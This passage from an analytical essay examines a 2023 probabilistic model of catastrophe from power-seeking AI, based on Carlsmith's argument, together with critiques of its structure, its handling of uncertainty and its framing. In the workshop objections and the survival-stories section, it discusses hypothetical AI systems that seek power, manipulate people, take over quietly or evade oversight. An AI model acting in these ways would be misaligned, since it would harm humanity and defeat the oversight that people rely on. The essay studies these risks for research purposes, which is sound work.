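Analytica then multiplies draws from the six distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation, and the article plots the results in two ways. The first plot uses the median of all reviewers for each question, with the reviewers' spread around it. About 10% of its results exceed 17%, and about 5% exceed 27%. For the second plot, the authors selected reviewers but did not state which ones, so the two plots cannot be combined or directly compared. Half of the results in the second plot are below 1%, and a tenth are above 15%.

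The authors describe these percentages as shares of experts, but they are shares of simulated results. Three of the twelve reviewers put the overall risk at 30% or more, whereas the first plot gives only a 5% chance of a figure above 27%. One likely reason is that the simulation draws the six answers independently, so a single run can combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about the human response. The reviewers' own answers were more consistent. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, were both well above the median on nearly every question after the first. The authors acknowledge that the answers are probably correlated, but their model does not represent this. Because there were only twelve reviewers, all chosen by one funder, the plots are better evidence of how much these people disagreed than of what experts in general believe.

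### Outside-view considerations

Carlsmith takes an inside view, estimating the risk from the causal steps of the case itself. An outside view starts from a class of similar cases. The authors discuss five outside-view considerations.

One is the second species argument. Humans gained power over other animals largely through intelligence, so a more intelligent kind of agent might gain power over humans. The authors note that this argument is simple and has faced scrutiny since Alan Turing's time.

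Another is the poor record of predictions of catastrophe. People who make them often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent the disaster, an error known as sleepwalk bias. They may forget that a warning can prompt people to act. The authors cite the Cold War, in which the rival powers avoided nuclear war despite their hostility.

It also seems unlikely that this century, of all centuries, would be the decisive one. The writer Holden Karnofsky counters that the present is already an unusual time, because economic growth is near its historical peak and can't continue at this rate for more than a few thousand years.

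The remaining two considerations are about forecasting. People who predict the distant future get little feedback on their mistakes, and arguments about AI alignment often depend on abstract concepts. Forecasters have also tended to exaggerate how much a new technology will change society. The paper quotes superforecasters from the 2022 tournament who expected AI progress to stall, as it had in earlier decades. Those forecasters underestimated AI progress, so this last consideration now carries less weight for AI than it did in 2023.

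The five considerations appear in the diagram as notes, joined by dashed arrows to the inputs they are meant to inform, and do not enter the calculation directly. The user considers them and enters a credence for each of two broad outside-view approaches, from 0 (the considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). The user also decides how much weight to give each reviewer, each outside-view approach and the main model.

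The article does not give the formula that combines them. It explains that a weight of 3 on the main model, with the outside view fixed at 1, makes the main model count three times as much, which fits a weighted average. On that reading, a user who gets 5% from the main model and 1% from the outside view arrives at

(3 × 5% + 1 × 1%) / 4 = 4%

A user who finds the second species argument convincing might enter 25% for the outside view instead, and the answer would be 10%.

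The harder part is choosing the credence. The second species argument at least bears on the chance of a catastrophe. A finding that futurists are often wrong is a reason to trust Carlsmith's argument less, but the user can't infer from it what the risk is if the argument fails. Mixing a sceptical outside view into Carlsmith's numbers also risks lowering the estimate twice for the same reason, because he had already tried to allow for outside-view doubts in his six probabilities, including the concern that specific visions of the future are usually wrong.

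### Objections from a workshop

A comment under the article describes a workshop about the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The copies of the comment do not name its writer, who writes about the model's default settings as their own and so was probably one of the authors.

Several participants wanted to split the claim about alignment into separate questions about how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. Even if alignment is hard, a careful company might manage it while a reckless competitor does not, and the aligned systems could then help with defence. The next question, about $1 trillion of damage, therefore covers very different scenarios. In some, aligned AI systems help with defence, in some, earlier accidents have put people on guard, and in others, a misaligned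 system appears too suddenly for anyone to respond.

This makes the later probabilities difficult to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the worlds in which alignment is hard have AI defenders. The chance of $1 trillion of damage is 30% in those worlds and 80% in the others, so the answer to the fourth question is 55%. The fifth question concerns only the worlds where the damage happened, and 73% of those have no defenders, because undefended worlds suffer damage more often. Users who still picture an even split will probably underestimate the chance that humanity loses power. Carlsmith had warned that people find it hard to imagine how much they should change their minds once the earlier steps have come true.

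Workshop participants also found the $1 trillion threshold an odd stage on the way to a takeover, because an AI system could gain resources legally, or take power through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing a visible disaster. This is a gap in the model, since a quiet takeover that skips the fourth step adds nothing to its total. Participants were also unsure whether money spent on defence should count as damage.

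Participants agreed that "advanced capabilities" was too vague, and suggested asking about specific skills such as hacking, economic manipulation or spreading propaganda. The order in which these skills arrive may matter. A system that understands its situation but plans poorly might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would serve as a warning. One with dangerous skills but little understanding of its situation could still do something terrible, such as designing a biological weapon. Another commenter replied that the APS concept was indeed too vague and that people read the six claims differently. The commenter still preferred "APS" to "AGI", because an AI system need not match every human ability to be dangerous.

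Another objection was that a catastrophe does not require a power-seeking AI, since rapid technological and social change might get out of control with no single culprit. Carlsmith had deliberately excluded such cases, as well as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. The model therefore estimates the risk from one route to catastrophe, not the total risk from AI.

The participants also recommended giving the outside view more than its default weight, so that it counted as much as the main model. They mentioned that financial markets did not seem to expect AI to transform the economy soon, and that few people outside the field had examined the arguments closely. This change makes the model more cautious about Carlsmith's argument, but not necessarily more optimistic. In the example above, equal weights would lower the sceptical user's answer from 4% to 3% but raise the other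 user's from 10% to 15%.

### Is this the model Tyler Cowen asked for?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that people worried about AI had no mathematical model of how the world would end. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* describes a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether he would publicly acknowledge one by 15 October 2023. A comment under the article, apparently by Joe Brenton, who created the question, suggested that this model might settle it.

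A reply that appears in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies* took a similar view, though the page does not make clear who wrote it. The writer argued that the model goes through the causal steps in order, and that technical models could supply the early ones, such as when APS systems will be feasible. The later steps depend on how people and governments react. The writer argued that the right method for these is to consult experts or run war games, since nobody expects a mathematical model of whether China and the United States will go to war over Taiwan.

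Another commenter thought Cowen instead wanted a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves, which could be used to work out what might go wrong. The commenter wrote that economists distinguish a model from a set of survey results. The first writer answered that equations are the wrong tool for such questions, just as economists cannot model how governments would respond to waves of climate refugees.

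The second commenter seems right about what this model does. It combines people's judgements consistently, but it doesn't explain why a company would release a dangerous system or why a government would fail to stop it. A model of incentives could show how a new law might change a company's behaviour, whereas the user of the 2023 model has to guess that effect and move a slider. But the incentive model would need numbers for motives and reactions that nobody has yet observed, so it would also depend on expert judgement.

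### A race against time

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. It received 135 entries, including one by Froolow, a pseudonymous modeller with experience in health economics. Froolow argued that people had worked hard on the numbers in Carlsmith's argument but had barely questioned its structure.

Froolow's example was whether alignment would be solved before a catastrophe. In a survey Froolow ran in 2022, the median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. With those dates fixed, the solution always comes too late. But respondents disagreed on the dates, and about 20% expected the solution first.

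Froolow therefore built a simulation of whether AI catastrophe, alignment or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war would happen first. Each run drew dates from the survey but kept the probability of every step fixed, so that only the new structure could change the result. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Humanity's chance of survival rose by less, because part of the drop came from runs in which another disaster happened first. Moving AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time for alignment research.

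The 2023 model has the same fixed structure as Carlsmith's, so the criticism also applies to it. The size of the effect is less certain. Froolow assumed that researchers would solve alignment in a single step and that the solution would remove the risk completely, and he acknowledged that someone with more knowledge of alignment could improve on this. Carlsmith's numbers may also already include some of the effect, because he allowed for up to 50 years of progress when he put the chance that alignment will be much harder at only 40%. A model that takes his figure and then adds a separate chance of solving alignment in time counts some of that progress twice.

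## Why adding uncertainty seemed to lower the risk

Before writing about the race between alignment and catastrophe, Froolow published "'Dissolving' AI Risk", an essay about the numbers in Carlsmith's argument. He claimed people overestimate the risk when they multiply six best guesses and ignore how unsure they are about each one.

Froolow asked readers of three online forums to put probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's six steps, and 42 people answered. Multiplying the typical answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking an answer for each step at random, so one forecast could mix the views of six people. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and his headline estimate was 1.6%.

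The estimate falls because a low probability affects a product more than a high one does. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and no later step can raise the total, since even a step at 100% leaves it unchanged.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander reproduced the effect in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They started with Carlsmith's six probabilities, whose product is 5%, and replaced each with wider and wider distributions while keeping its median fixed. The median result fell to about 0.75% for the widest distributions they plotted, and it kept falling as the distributions widened further.

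The drop in estimated risk looked like a paradox to Chrisman and his colleagues. Knowing less about AI should not make the world safer, and if it did, research that reduced the uncertainty would seem to make catastrophe more likely. They concluded that the drop is an illusion that comes from looking at the median.

### The mean and the median

Their explanation rests on a standard formula for two uncertain quantities, *x* and *y*:

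E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

E stands for the mean, and cov, the covariance, measures whether the two quantities tend to be high together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of their means, however uncertain each quantity is.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds. If the two probabilities are independent, their product is 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half the time and 0.81 a quarter of the time. The median is 0.09, but the 0.81 results raise the mean to 0.25, which is also the product of two point estimates of 0.5.

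Someone who decides by expected utility, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, needs the mean. In this example, the overall chance of catastrophe is 25%, so a precaution that removed the risk completely but had drawbacks as bad as a 15% chance of catastrophe would be worth taking. A person who went by the median of 9% would turn it down and bear the 25% risk.

The spread still matters if people can learn more before they decide. If research could reveal the true probabilities, they would take the precaution only when the risk was 81%. Their expected loss, counting both the precaution and the remaining risk, would drop from 15% to 8.5% of the loss from a catastrophe. This supports Froolow's advice that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The authors also say that meta-uncertainty indicates how much new information might change someone's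 beliefs. But a wide spread of opinion does not guarantee that any affordable research would settle the question.

Froolow's figures fit the formula, since the plain averages of his respondents' answers multiply to 9.7% and his simulated forecasts average 9.65%. He got 1.6% by averaging the log-odds of the forecasts, which gives very small probabilities much more influence. He thought this was a reasonable way to combine forecasts, though he cared more about the whole distribution than about any single number.

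"A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk" goes too far in saying that the median of a product falls as uncertainty grows, regardless of the shape of the distributions. The median does fall with the distributions in the paper's model. But suppose the probabilities of two independent steps each have an 80% chance of being 0.6 and a 20% chance of being 0.1. Each has a mean of 0.5, but the median of their product is 0.36, which is higher than the 0.25 that results from fixing both at 0.5.

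### When the estimates rise and fall together

The mean stays the same only if the estimates are independent. Suppose the two steps are perfectly correlated, so that both are 0.1 or both are 0.9, with equal probability. The product is then either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41. Uncertainty has raised the risk itself by 0.16, which is the covariance between the two estimates.

The difference grows with more steps. The mean product of six steps of this kind is 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they are perfectly correlated.

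Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which accounts for one kind of dependence but not for errors that affect several estimates at once. For example, someone who has underestimated how capable and hard to control AI systems will be has probably set several of the six numbers too low. The paper's model also leaves out such errors, because it draws the six inputs independently.

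In Froolow's survey, mixing answers from different people seems to have lowered the average risk by almost half. The average was about 9.6% with mixed answers and 17.3% when he multiplied each respondent's own answers together. The comparison is inexact because some answers were missing.

The same dispute came up in a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The review *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* pointed out that if things are 90% likely to go wrong at each of five stages, the chance that they go wrong at all five is only 59%. A commenter replied that errors in those 90% estimates would be correlated. If the true probability is equally likely to be 80% at every stage or 100% at every stage, the average is still 90% per stage, but the chance that things go wrong at all five is 66%.

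### Fixed medians and a falling mean

The mean risk in the authors' model falls "ever so slightly" as they add uncertainty. They attribute this to keeping each input's median fixed instead of its mean. As a logit-normal distribution spreads out around a fixed median, its mean moves towards 50%, so the means of Carlsmith's four inputs above 50% fall and those of his two inputs at 40% rise.

A modest spread lowers the mean risk only slightly, from 5.1% to about 4.8% with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A standard deviation of 2 lowers it to about 4.1%, a fifth below the original 5.1%. The reviewers' answers on whether humanity would lose power were even more spread out than that.

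As the spread grows without limit, each input becomes about equally likely to be near 0% or near 100%, so its mean tends to 50%. The mean of the product of the six inputs then tends to (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, whatever the starting values are. If all six medians were 20%, their product would be only 0.0064%, and the same procedure would raise the risk about 240-fold.

The authors' remark is therefore right for moderate uncertainty but not in general. A user who gives a step a 40% probability should keep the mean at 40% when adding uncertainty. As the authors note, the average risk then does not change.

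### Are we alone in the galaxy?

Froolow borrowed his method from "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why nobody had seen any sign of aliens when the galaxy has so many stars. In January 2023, Englander, Chrisman and Trachtman, with Henrion, published an article for Lumina in which they rebuilt the 2018 model in Analytica.

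The model uses the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 to estimate *N*, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced single estimates with ranges. For every factor except f_l, they treated each order of magnitude within the range as equally likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
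|---|---|---|
| R* | New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of habitable planets where life begins | Almost 0 to almost 1 |
| f_i | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent civilisations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation is detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

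The 2018 paper put the chance that no other detectable civilisation exists in the galaxy at about 52%. Chrisman and his co-authors could not reproduce this exactly, even after examining the original code. The paper contained two ways of calculating f_l, and they could not tell which one produced which result, so they built both. The first version gave a 48% chance that we are alone, and the second gave 84%. In the first version, using the median of each factor as a point estimate gives 2,000 civilisations and no chance of being alone.

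They also criticised the range for the origin of life. In the first version, the middle half of the distribution for the number of times life begins on a habitable planet runs from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴. With a range this wide, life begins on almost every habitable planet or on almost none, with hardly anything in between. The second version breaks this number down into the time available, the volume of suitable material and the rate at which life forms in it. They doubted that these quantities were any easier to estimate.

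They then tried less extreme assumptions. The chance of being alone was 17% when they fixed f_l at 16%, and 23% when they gave it a distribution that averaged about 9%. The main conclusion of the 2018 paper still holds, since an empty galaxy would not be very surprising at these odds, but much of the original 52% came from the extreme range used for f_l.

### Why the effect is real for aliens

The 2018 paper gives a simpler example of the effect of uncertainty. Suppose nine factors determine whether a star has a civilisation, and each is exactly 0.1. The chance for any one star is then one in a billion, so the expected number of civilisations among 100 billion stars is 100, and the chance that there are none is practically zero. If each factor could instead be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the chance that there are none rises to 21%.

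"A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk" (2023) explains the difference by what each model estimates. The Fermi model estimates how much of the distribution of *N* lies below one. This is a question about a quantile, and adding uncertainty to a product moves more of the distribution towards low values. Carlsmith's model estimates how likely a single catastrophe is, which is the mean of the possible probabilities.

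The quantile matters for aliens because all the stars share the same unknown factors. The two-step example shows this when applied to ten planets that all face the same unknown risk of catastrophe. With a fixed risk of 25%, the chance that all ten escape is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If the shared risk is instead 1%, 9% or 81%, with the odds given earlier, the chance is about 42%. For a single planet, the chance of escape is 75% in both cases.

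"A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk" is right that the fall in risk is an illusion for Carlsmith's question, because humanity faces the catastrophe he describes on only one planet. The fall would be real if the same unknown risk came up repeatedly, as it may over a long enough future.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

Carlsmith's framing is conjunctive, meaning that a catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold. In the reverse framing, a catastrophe happens unless several safeguards all hold. If survival requires both steps in the earlier example, the probability of catastrophe is one minus their product. Its mean is 0.75, the same as with point estimates of 0.5, but its median is 0.91. Adding uncertainty again changes only the median, but here it makes catastrophe seem more likely.

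Rewording Carlsmith's six claims as negatives would not change the risk estimate. "Alignment will be much harder" at 40% and "alignment will not be much harder" at 60% express the same belief, with or without a distribution around it. The reverse framing makes a different claim about the world, and in the example it raises the mean from 25% to 75%. The choice of framing can therefore affect the estimate much more than the amount of uncertainty added.

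Part of the case for treating catastrophe as needing many steps is that humanity has survived earlier threats without ever having a complete plan. A model in which people survive only if they meet a fixed list of conditions leaves out improvised responses, which many experts think could succeed. If there are many ways to reduce the risk, people could fail at one and still survive.

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks AI is different because many groups are trying to build AGI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, in his view, someone would have to build an aligned system first and quickly use it to remove the danger from the others. His view depends on his beliefs that alignment is extremely hard, that capabilities will grow fast and that other countermeasures will probably fail.

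Martin, Chrisman and Englander think people should be uncertain about which of the two framings to use, because the choice depends on how they expect a catastrophe to happen. They suggest comparing Carlsmith's model with a second one in which success requires technical alignment, coordination and good decisions about deployment. They also suggest shortening his argument to three questions: when AGI will arrive, how hard alignment is, and how likely a takeover is if alignment fails. This would leave fewer places to overlook other routes to disaster.

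The published model contains only Carlsmith's version. Participants at the workshop on the model thought this version leaned towards optimism, but they didn't want to simply replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism. Declining to choose between the two is reasonable, but users of the model can express that view only by adjusting their answers by hand.

### Starting from survival

A more recent attempt, *AI Survival Stories* by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), begins with four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. With alignment, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, and with oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

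They are partly meant to shift the burden of proof. A detailed story of destruction is easy to call speculative, but someone who expects humanity to survive also relies on a story about the future. Suppose an optimist gives the two plateaus a combined 50% chance of success. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, the optimist must be more than 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail.

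Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier stories failing. Despite the change of emphasis, this has the same mathematical form as Carlsmith's argument rather than the one Soares favours. Cappelen and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the inputs: a 90% chance of success for each story gives a 0.01% risk of destruction, 50% gives 6.25%, and 10% gives about 66%. They consider the 90% figure unreasonable because every story faces serious difficulties.

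These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070. The longer period especially matters for oversight, because in this scenario humanity survives only if oversight never fails disastrously. If it had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, humanity's chance of lasting 2,000 years would be about 14%.

Here uncertainty can also lower the actual risk. Suppose the annual risk is either zero or 0.2%, with equal odds, and stays the same every year. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of lasting 2,000 years is now 51%, almost all of it from the possibility that the risk is zero. Cappelen and his co-authors give a reason to doubt that the risk is zero. Once systems seem safe, they argue, developers will make them more powerful, which creates new dangers.

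Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that one success may not be enough. She draws on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh to distinguish a single decisive event from damage that accumulates. Widespread use of AI could gradually weaken connected institutions until a shock brings them down, as banks became fragile before a financial crisis. This could happen without extremely powerful AI, so a technical plateau would not rule it out. If she is right, survival needs more than one safeguard, and multiplying the probabilities of the four failures underestimates the risk.

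In *What are the odds?*, another commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should assign a higher probability of destruction than might first appear. The probability depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. Giving each safeguard a 50% chance leads to a 6.25% risk, whereas treating the four survival stories and destruction as five equally likely endings leads to 20%. Grossi also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. As these terms are usually used, a gambler who knows the odds faces risk, and one who does not faces uncertainty.
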